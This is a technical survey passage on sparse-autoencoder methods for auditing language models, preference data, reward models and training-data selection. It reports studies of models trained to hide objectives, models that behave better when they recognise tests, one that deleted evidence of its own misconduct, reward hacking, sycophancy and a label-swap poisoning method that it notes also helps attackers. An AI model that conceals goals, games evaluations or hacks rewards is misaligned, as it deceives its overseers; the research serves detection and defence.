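$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

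If a concept exists only in the chat model, its direction in the base model should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

A value near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, near 0.5 as shared, and near 0 as base-only.

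But the training penalty can also shrink a direction to zero. Early crosscoders penalised each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.2 per unit. Minimising the squared error plus the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each contribution, which leaves 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is then exactly 1, and the concept looks new although the base model already had a weak version of it.

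The same penalty can also split a shared concept into two features, one chat-only and one base-only. If the two fire together, their combined penalty is exactly the same as for one shared feature, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with perfectly matching directions.

A feature can be checked by dividing the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero means that the concept really is specific to the chat model. In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only failed such checks. A second crosscoder, trained with a top-k rule, had far fewer false chat-only features. This rule has no penalty on length, and it limits how many features can be active at once, so two features use up two of the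 limited places. The real chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions to the model, and several different reasons to refuse.

A developer who used the older design to identify what post-training had added would have gotten a long, mostly wrong list. The newer design is more reliable, but Minder and colleagues tested it on one layer of a small model.

### Latent attribution

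Ranking features by change also requires a second model for comparison, and the features that change most may not cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to address both problems. They take one model and a prompt that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and estimate which features of the prompt's activations made the bad response more likely.

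The direct way to find out would be to set one feature's direction to its average level and see how much less probable the response became. Doing this for each of two million features would take too long, so they approximate all the results at once from the gradient, which measures how a small change in the activation would alter the model's loss on the response. A higher loss means a less probable response. For feature $i$ at token $t$, the attribution score is

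$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation, $\bar{h}$ is its average over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The second factor is how far the feature is above its usual level, and the first is how much each unit of it matters to the response.

Suppose one feature is 5 units above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.01, while another is 1 unit above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Their attribution scores are 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the second feature ranks higher by attribution, even though the first would rank higher by activation.

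Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the score for a good response from the score for a bad one. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. Averaging over many such pairs reduces the influence of any one prompt. The method relies on the gradient staying roughly constant as the feature returns to its average level, and can be badly wrong where it doesn't, so they still test the top features by steering.

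The first case was a model with emergent misalignment from training on bad health advice, studied with 35 pairs of responses. The second was a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't, studied with 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour when features were ranked by attribution than when they were ranked by how much their activations differed from those of a separate, well-behaved model. The top 100 features by attribution also had a larger average steering effect.

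The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers called it "provocative". It was also the strongest feature for steering towards each fault, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Yet the texts that activated it most were long political arguments, and GPT-5 described them that way. A developer searching the labels for sycophancy would have missed it. The feature may also be too broad for a precise repair, because suppressing it might affect legitimate argument.

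Attribution works without an earlier model, but it is a tool for explaining a known problem, so the developer must already have examples of the fault and be able to tell good responses from bad ones.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

Researchers plant faults in models to test whether auditors can find them without being told what they are. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded. The 2025 study also used two methods that don't require access to activations: having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Either method can reveal information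 that the model has learned to hide when it responds as the assistant.

A score of three out of four can't show how much SAEs contributed, because teams differ in both skill and tools, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes automated auditors, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated auditor to compare tools across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, or writing code that passes only the tests provided. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

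The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general questions, listed the top 50 features on each token, and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
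| Text continuation, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty with a dense vector | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model, with one clear exception. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when a user raised specific legislation. In one version, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15.

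Part of the problem was that the auditor used the evidence poorly. On a model that wrote code to fit specific tests, the SAE features included ones for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the right kind of task. A more capable auditor might do better with the same features, and the success rates also depend on how well the researchers prepared each tool. For now, having a helper model write varied prompts is the best choice for a developer with time for only one extra method.

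Anthropic has also tested its production audit as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had no training in concealment, which made them much easier to catch than the models in AuditBench.

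### Features in pre-release audits

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks, includes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. They first checked that the SAE still fitted other snapshots by measuring its reconstruction error and sparsity, which stayed stable.

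On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the features that rose the most were about artificial content, with labels including "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". Two features about harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas and jailbreaks about misaligned AIs fell, which Anthropic took as a sign of real improvement. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out, though Anthropic stresses that this doesn't rule out deception.

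The rise in features for fakery suggested evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely did anything harmful in those responses. Developers can exclude them, but not the responses in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

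Anthropic therefore suppressed the representation, using ten sparse features and four dense vectors. Each dense vector was the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 prompts that invited misconduct, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. With one of the dense vectors suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

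Random features were an important control because pushing a model hard enough in any direction could damage its judgment. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength reduced talk of testing less than suppressing the chosen features did, and it caused no misconduct. The chosen features may still partly represent good behaviour as well as awareness of tests. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely given what the features mean, but can't rule it out.

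The size of the effect depended on the test:

| Test | Mentioned testing, unmodified | Misconduct, unmodified | Misconduct, awareness suppressed | Misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The largest effect came from scenarios very similar to ones used in the model's training. In longer audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but Anthropic saw no sign that it pursued harmful goals of its own. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessors. Evaluation awareness seems to explain some but not all of its improvement.

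The features were much less useful as detectors. Anthropic tested them on an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved more often. In responses that didn't mention testing, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. So a feature that changes behaviour when researchers suppress it may still predict misconduct poorly.

Later system cards use features to check the training process as well as to compare snapshots. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) has sections on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and on "transgressive action" features. *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of that card, describes a pipeline that periodically sampled post-training transcripts and flagged them using SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking and deception. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, reports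 that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal representations indicate it recognises these actions as transgressive. Giving the model better information about what counts as misconduct would therefore not be enough to fix this fault.

Evaluation awareness has grown. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour so far were modest. In the audits reported in the Mythos 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that 43% of transcripts showed awareness that appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that the card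 doesn't estimate how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A judge's view that a readout is connected to a choice is also weaker evidence of an effect than the suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5.

Changing the prompt gives some idea of the effect without access to activations. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that added one line to a coding task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one artificial task, but it suggests that the effect may no longer be modest.

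These findings have so far influenced how Anthropic tests its models more than whether it releases them. The Sonnet 4.5 audit led the company to call for more realistic evaluations, but the card's account of the audit reports no change to the model's training or release. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic attributed this change to newly disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a feature. It had also discussed these incidents in its August 2026 risk report.

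## Finding what preference data and reward models will teach

A developer who traces a fault in a finished model has already run the training that caused it. The preference data exists before training, as does the reward model if the pipeline uses one, and sparse features can help a developer search both for traits that training is likely to reinforce.

### From response pairs to hypotheses

Bhalla and colleagues built a pipeline for this and tested it on the DPO part of Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on the resulting model. The main version of the pipeline has five steps:

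1. Run both responses in each pair through the model and the SAE, and record the share of tokens on which each feature fires.
2. Cluster features that tend to fire on the same texts. This counteracts feature splitting, the tendency of an SAE to divide one broad concept among several narrow features. The team got 814 clusters.
3. Group the pairs by which feature clusters appear in either response. This gave 512 groups, with a median of 401 pairs.
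4. Score each pair on each feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score $u$ is the average over the cluster's features.
5. Compare the average score inside each group of pairs with the average outside it.

For group $k$ and feature cluster $m$, the result is

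$$\Delta_{k,m} = \bar{u}_m(\text{pairs in group } k) - \bar{u}_m(\text{all other pairs})$$

Step 3 does not use information about which response was chosen. If the team had grouped pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, pairs that favour refusals would have ended up together, and finding that the group favours refusals would have been circular.

Suppose a refusal cluster has two features, one for apologies and one for phrases like "I can't help". Of four pairs, the two about weapons form a group:

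| Pair | Topic | Fires on chosen | Fires on rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons | Neither | Both | −1 |
| 2 | Weapons | Apology | Both | −0.5 |
| 3 | Cooking | Apology | Neither | +0.5 |
| 4 | Travel | Neither | Neither | 0 |

The average is −0.75 inside the group and +0.25 outside it, so $\Delta$ is −1. The hypothesis is that training on these pairs will make the model refuse less often when the subject is weapons.

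Comparing the group with zero would mix its own preference with patterns that hold across the dataset. For example, if chosen responses are usually longer, many features may fire more on the chosen side whatever the topic. If both weapons pairs had scored +0.25, the average elsewhere, $\Delta$ would be zero. But the subtraction also cancels any preference that is equally strong in every group, even though the model sees more examples of it than of any other. To find such preferences, a developer also needs the average over the whole dataset.

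With 512 groups and 814 clusters, there are more than 400,000 combinations to test, and some will show large effects by chance. The team therefore calculates $\Delta$ separately on each half of the data and keeps a combination only if both results have the same sign. About half of all chance effects would pass this filter, but the team also ranks the combinations by the smaller of the two results, which moves chance effects down the list.

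### Starting from responses or from prompts

This version starts from a concept in the responses and looks for the parts of the dataset that reward or penalise it. A second version starts from the prompts. It clusters features that fire on the same prompts and selects the pairs whose prompts express a cluster most strongly. It then tests how the chosen responses in those pairs differ from the rejected ones, again comparing this difference with the one in the other pairs.

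The prompt view can separate cases that look the same in an overall count. If chosen responses contain more refusals, the model may learn to refuse unsafe requests, or to refuse harmless requests for advice. A developer would want it to learn only the first behavior.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the SFT model on Dolci with DPO. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each feature cluster's activity changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in the observed changes for the response view (R² = 0.9) and 58% for the prompt view.

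An R² of 0.9 is impressive for predictions made without the trained model, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from the training dataset, and SAE features were used both to make the predictions and to measure the outcomes. A cluster with a misleading label could therefore still be predicted well, and the test would miss any concept that the SAE doesn't capture. The team also needed ordinary behavioural tests to check what the clusters meant.

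The team attributes the weaker result for prompts to the small size of its prompt clusters, which often cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. That may be too few pairs to change the model noticeably.

### What the audit found in Dolci

The response view showed many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. The model was indeed less safe on standard safety tests after DPO. In one example, the SFT model refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model mostly did as asked and added disclaimers.

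The same decline appeared in two Olmo 3 models trained on Dolci and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. DPO also made the models refuse fewer *harmless* requests, which is an improvement, so it seems to have reduced refusals in general.

The prompt view revealed narrower problems. When users presented speculative physics, the chosen responses tended to adopt their framing instead of correcting it. On sensitive subjects, such as recovery from a difficult experience at work, the data favoured responses with many links. The researchers checked the links their trained model produced and found that almost all were invented. Other clusters rewarded fan fiction about taboo subjects and knowledge of which benchmark a question came from. The last makes the model's benchmark scores harder to trust. All four behaviours increased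 after DPO.

The SFT model already scored high on a set of sycophancy tests, and DPO changed its score only slightly, so the physics result does not mean that Dolci made the model more sycophantic in general. Even with a dense probe for sycophancy, the researchers found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics cluster. The earlier finding that DPO made Olmo 3 much more sycophantic may still be right, because it came from a different model and a different test.

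### Explaining the annotators' choices

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse features to find which differences between responses predict people's choices. It converts each response to a text embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text, and trains an SAE on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, rather than on a language model's activations. The SAE has only 32 features, so a person can read the entire list. About four are active per pair.

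GPT-5 labels each feature from five example pairs, and the researchers discard labels that don't predict the feature's activity on new pairs. They then estimate each feature's effect with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, positive when response A has more of it, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including length stops the regression from crediting a feature merely because it appears in longer answers. Other confounders remain, so $\beta_j$ measures an association with the choice rather than a causal effect.

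Movva and colleagues distinguish what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If both responses in every pair express secular values, the dataset can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional values, however many annotators label it. A developer can check for such gaps before paying for labels. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 models, the answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four deliberately diverse answers to each prompt, and these differ more in content.

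The team applied the method to seven datasets. Some of the associations were large:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

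Developers commonly combine HH-RLHF with LMArena and may therefore train on opposite preferences about unsafe requests. When the team relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

As with detectors, the sparse features predicted preferences less well than the dense methods, achieving 84% of the dense embeddings' improvement over guessing and 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's. But there is some evidence that the sparse features reflect people's reasons. In 60% of cases, an annotator's written explanation matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The analysis leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

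Another approach uses a language model instead of an SAE to describe the data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses preferences into written principles, which AI annotators then test. Movva and colleagues report that their features outperform this method.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar comparison for text in general, without needing preference pairs. Its method represents each document by the strengths of its SAE features, then uses them to compare, cluster and search collections. It found larger differences between datasets than language models did, at one-half to one-eighth of the cost. It also showed that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models, and found phrases in the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, that had come to trigger particular behaviour.

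The three methods suit different stages of the work. Movva's method needs only the responses and labels, so a developer can use it before choosing a model. The document method can compare a model's outputs with those of another model or an earlier version. Bhalla's method requires an SAE for the model in question, but it is the only one of the three tested by predicting the results of a full DPO run.

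### When a pattern doesn't become a behaviour

A strong preference in the data may have little effect on the model. If the model already strongly favours the polite response in every pair, DPO has little left to correct, so training could change the model very little even if the politeness cluster leans heavily towards the chosen side. The feature scores don't reflect this because they describe the responses, not how the model ranks them.

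Correlated features are harder to deal with because, if the chosen responses are both more cautious and more formal, the model may learn either trait or both. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it wasn't the reason people chose a response. Knowing the annotators' reasons would therefore not be enough to predict what training will do.

A behaviour can also come from another dataset. Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to remove the taboo fan fiction from the preference pairs, but after training the model still wrote more of it than before. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the SFT data. They suggest that SFT taught the behaviour and related preference pairs strengthened it, though they haven't tested this directly. The finding is still a good reason to audit the SFT data as well.

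The predictions are least reliable for rare clusters, which may still matter. An invented link to a support service can do harm even if the subject comes up only once in a thousand conversations, and such a change would hardly affect average scores on a general benchmark. For the physics and fan-fiction clusters, the researchers wrote new prompts based on the cluster and compared the model's answers before and after training. This takes more work than reading a ranked list, but it measures the behaviour directly.

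### Features that move the reward

Developers can also examine a separate reward model, since it has already learned from the preferences. In an early example, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* identified the features that most raised and lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, then used them to write a "jailbreak" response by hand.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use such features to find the training pairs that matter most for safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and an SAE on each model's activations. For each feature, they added up its strength over all chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), reading only the last token of each sentence. The contrast is

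$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the team kept 32 with the highest rating. This step removes features that separate the responses for reasons other than safety, such as format. A pair gets a high safety score if its chosen response has more of the safe features and fewer of the unsafe ones per token than its rejected response.

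The researchers tested the scores by poisoning the data. They swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on safety and on ordinary chat. For comparison, they swapped random pairs and pairs chosen by the original model's reward scores. With 5% of labels swapped, the smaller model's results were:

| Pairs swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
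| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by sparse features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The pairs found using the features affect safety and little else. Swapping 0.5% of labels, around 500 pairs, reduced the safety score to 83.1. This can help an auditor decide which labels to check first, but it is equally useful to an attacker.

Cleaning the data had a much smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. In the smaller model, removing random pairs left safety between 91.2 and 93.0, depending on the share removed, so some of the gain could be noise. The larger model's result is more convincing because feature-based cleaning beat both alternatives at every share tested. Neither experiment included a dense probe or a text classifier for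 refusals, which might have found the same pairs. The tests also didn't train a language model on the reward model's scores.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores of process reward models without retraining them. These models score each step of a mathematical solution, and a search procedure keeps and extends the highest-scoring partial solutions. In one case, the reward model gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

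The researchers label a step as reward hacking if it is wrong but scores highly. They train SAEs on the reward model and use a t-test to find features whose average strength differs between these steps and all others. To remove a feature's influence, they set it to each of its typical values in turn, record the resulting score, and average the scores according to how common each value is:

$$R_{\text{adj}}(x) = \sum_z R(x \text{ with the feature set to } z)\,P(z)$$

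Suppose a stylistic feature is absent from 80% of steps, and a step would score 0.60 without it and 0.95 with it. The step's adjusted score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67 whether or not it contains the feature, so the style no longer raises the reward.

Accuracy improved in all 12 combinations of solver, reward model and test. The average rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH, a set of difficult problems, and from 77.9% to 79.5% on the easier GSM8K. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of hacked steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected normal steps. Adjusting random features did almost nothing, so the improvement depends on which features are adjusted.

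The causal argument requires these features to represent misleading style, which is less certain. Every hacked step has a high score by definition, but the comparison group includes low-scoring steps. A feature that appears in any high-scoring step, right or wrong, could therefore pass the t-test, and averaging it out would discard useful information. Comparing hacked steps only with correct steps that score equally high would better isolate the fault.

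Both methods need access to the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, instead reconstruct a reward from behaviour, using only responses from the language model before and after reinforcement learning. For each prompt, a new network $R$ sees one response $y^+$ from the trained model and four responses $y_j^-$ from the original. It learns to pick out the first by maximising

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{R(x,y_j^-)}}$$

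The network ends in a linear layer, which multiplies its final activation by a weight vector $w$ to get the score. An SAE rewrites that activation as a sum of features, so the score also becomes a sum:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $c$ is a constant. Each term is one feature's contribution to the score. If $c$ is zero and a response scores 3.0, the contributions might be 1.2 for a direct answer, 0.5 for examples and 1.3 for restating the question. An ordinary SAE might lose information that affects the score, so the training loss includes an extra penalty for errors in the reward.

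The researchers calculate each feature's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking. They flag a feature as suspicious if that average is positive and more than two standard deviations above the feature's usual level. In models that had learned to write needlessly long answers, this method flagged 22 features, including ones for restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding.

On five known reward models, the reconstruction's rank correlation with the true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. A language model trained on the reconstructed reward was almost as good as the original, winning 46–49% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. But many different rewards could explain the same behaviour, so the reconstruction may not match how the original reward model works.

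The flagged features detected hacked responses with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across three kinds of reward hacking. The original reward score and simple rules, such as one based on length, reached 0.58 to 0.79. Further training that penalised the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

This audit happens after reinforcement learning, so it can't prevent the first faulty run. It also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, which means the developer must already know what to look for. A developer with that many examples could instead train a dense probe on the same network, but Beigi and colleagues don't report whether the scorecard would detect more than the probe.

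## Choosing training data and tests by feature coverage

Gaps in training data can also cause problems. If a safety dataset has no requests about stalking, the model may not learn to refuse them. A developer who sorts the data by topic will notice the gap only if stalking is on the list of topics. An SAE's features provide a different list, of concepts the model already represents, and the developer can run the data through the model and the SAE to find features that never fire.

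### Measuring coverage

Write $F(x)$ for the set of features that fire on example $x$, and $F(D)$ for the set that fire on at least one example in dataset $D$. The dataset's feature coverage of a target set $T$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{|F(D) \cap T|}{|T|}$$

Suppose $T$ contains five features, for burglary, phishing, drug dealing, exam cheating and stalking, and the dataset has three examples:

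| Example | Target features that fire | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Burglary, drug dealing | 40% |
| 2 | Burglary | 40% |
| 3 | Burglary, phishing | 60% |

A hundred more requests about burglary would leave coverage at 60%, while a single request about stalking would raise it to 80%. But a feature also counts as covered if it activates weakly on one token of one example, which may be too little to teach the model anything. Coverage also depends on which features are included in the target set. Some researchers use every feature in the dictionary, including any for punctuation, and others have a language model pick the relevant features based on their labels.

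### Selecting a small, varied subset

In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) used feature coverage to choose small subsets of SFT data. They trained an SAE with 131,072 features on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and counted a feature as active if its activation was above 10. Their greedy method goes through the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and keeps each one that activates a feature not yet covered. If it reaches the end before the subset is full, it clears the list of covered features and starts again on the remaining examples.

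A second rule, meant for larger subsets, keeps an example if it activates less than 80% of the features covered so far. As published, the rule gets easier to pass as the subset grows, because one example is very unlikely to activate 80% of a large set of features.

The team compared these rules with four others. #InsTag labels the intentions behind each instruction and looks for new ones. A dense filter skips examples whose embeddings are too close to one already chosen. The last two take the longest instructions or the longest responses. Llama 2 13B, trained on subsets of a 70,000-example dataset, followed this percentage of the instructions in IFEval, a test with automatically checkable instructions:

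| Selection rule | 1,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, greedy | 40.05 | 50.96 | 48.20 |
| SAE, overlap limit | 41.33 | 44.24 | 48.44 |
| #InsTag | 41.13 | 46.16 | 47.36 |
| Dense filter | 38.25 | 44.48 | 46.40 |
| Longest instructions | 38.61 | 45.08 | 47.72 |
| Longest responses | 40.29 | 43.53 | 44.96 |

Training on the greedy rule's 3,000 examples came close to the full dataset's score of 52.04. But the rule didn't consistently beat choosing the longest instructions. On Alpaca, a second dataset, it was 9.5 points ahead with 1,000 examples, 0.4 ahead with 3,000 and 3 behind with 5,000. The effect of coverage is also hard to separate from that of length, because the number of active features correlates strongly with text length (0.92) and both SAE rules start with the longest instructions. The comparison doesn't include a random subset.

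Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *H-MSAE*. They chose 50,000 of the 939,000 conversations in the Tulu 3 dataset, capped the number from each length range, and included random selection as a baseline. Their SAE reads a single dense embedding of each conversation rather than a language model's activations at each token. Their method gives credit for repeated coverage of a feature, but less each time. If the credit grew as the square root of the feature's total strength in the subset, a second equally strong example would add only 41% as much as the first.

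Qwen3 models of three sizes scored higher after training on this subset than on a random one or the full dataset. The 8B model scored 0.98 points higher with this subset than with one chosen by MIG, a method based on generated tags, and this subset took about a fifth as long to select. The sparse-feature method also weights examples by a quality score, so some of the gain may come from that score rather than the features.

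In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) argue that selection should use how strongly and steadily features fire, not just whether they do. Their method finds a few features that are prominent across the dataset, swaps one for a random feature to add some variety, and picks the examples that express the resulting set most strongly, which is nearly the opposite of seeking coverage.

When trained on 100 Alpaca examples selected using sparse features, Qwen3 8B won 13.66% of comparisons against a reference model, compared with 12.00% for 100 random examples and 12.16% for the full dataset. Two selection methods that don't use an SAE did better, at 15.60% and 14.77%. On a second model and dataset, selection by sparse features had the highest win rate, but every method won less than 1% of comparisons. The same four features ranked highest for both datasets, so the ranking may reflect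 what instruction datasets have in common more than what matters in a particular one.

### Writing examples for missing features

Selection can't help if nothing in the pool activates a feature. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, generate the missing examples instead:

1. GPT-4o mini describes the features of an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and judges which are relevant to the task.
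2. The researchers run a broad reference dataset and their existing data through the SAE. Relevant features that fire on the first but not the second are missing.
3. For each missing feature, a language model writes a few examples from the description. The researchers pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly.
4. The language model sees this pair as a demonstration and writes more examples. The researchers keep those that activate the feature most strongly.

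The pair helps because an example can fit a feature's description without activating the feature. In data for detecting toxic requests, using pairs raised coverage from 69.6% to 81.8%.

The team compared the method with seven other ways of generating data, using the same number of examples for each:

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Best other method | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | Area under the precision–recall curve | 38.97 | 58.83 | 62.60 |
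| Reward modelling | Accuracy | 62.90 | 72.75 | 76.22 |
| Instruction following | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 1.80 | 11.06 | 21.26 |

For toxicity, the researchers also tried filling gaps between clusters of dense activations, which scored 45.57, and writing examples for randomly chosen SAE features, which scored 50.61. This is one of the clearer advantages of sparse features over dense activations, though clustering is a crude way to use dense activations. A random feature may be irrelevant to toxicity as well as already covered, so the comparison with random features changes two things at once. Choosing randomly among only the relevant features would show how much finding gaps matters.

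Across datasets made in different ways, coverage correlated with performance at 0.95 for toxicity and between 0.72 and 0.88 for the other tasks. Covering more of the missing features also helped when the number of generated examples was fixed at 200. Weighting features by how often or how strongly they fired changed the toxicity score by less than a point. This is evidence, at least for toxicity, against the argument that coverage must measure more than whether a feature is present.

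### Safety data for Qwen

*Qwen-Scope* applies a similar method to safety training for Qwen3-8B. The team took a sample of WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, some written as jailbreaks, and ran it through the SAE at layer 30. A judge model scored each feature's description for relevance to safety training. Relevant features that never fired on the sample became the first targets.

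For each target feature, a language model wrote a plain request based on the feature's description, then rewrote it in the style of different jailbreaks. The model refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones normally. The team kept an example only if the target feature fired on it.

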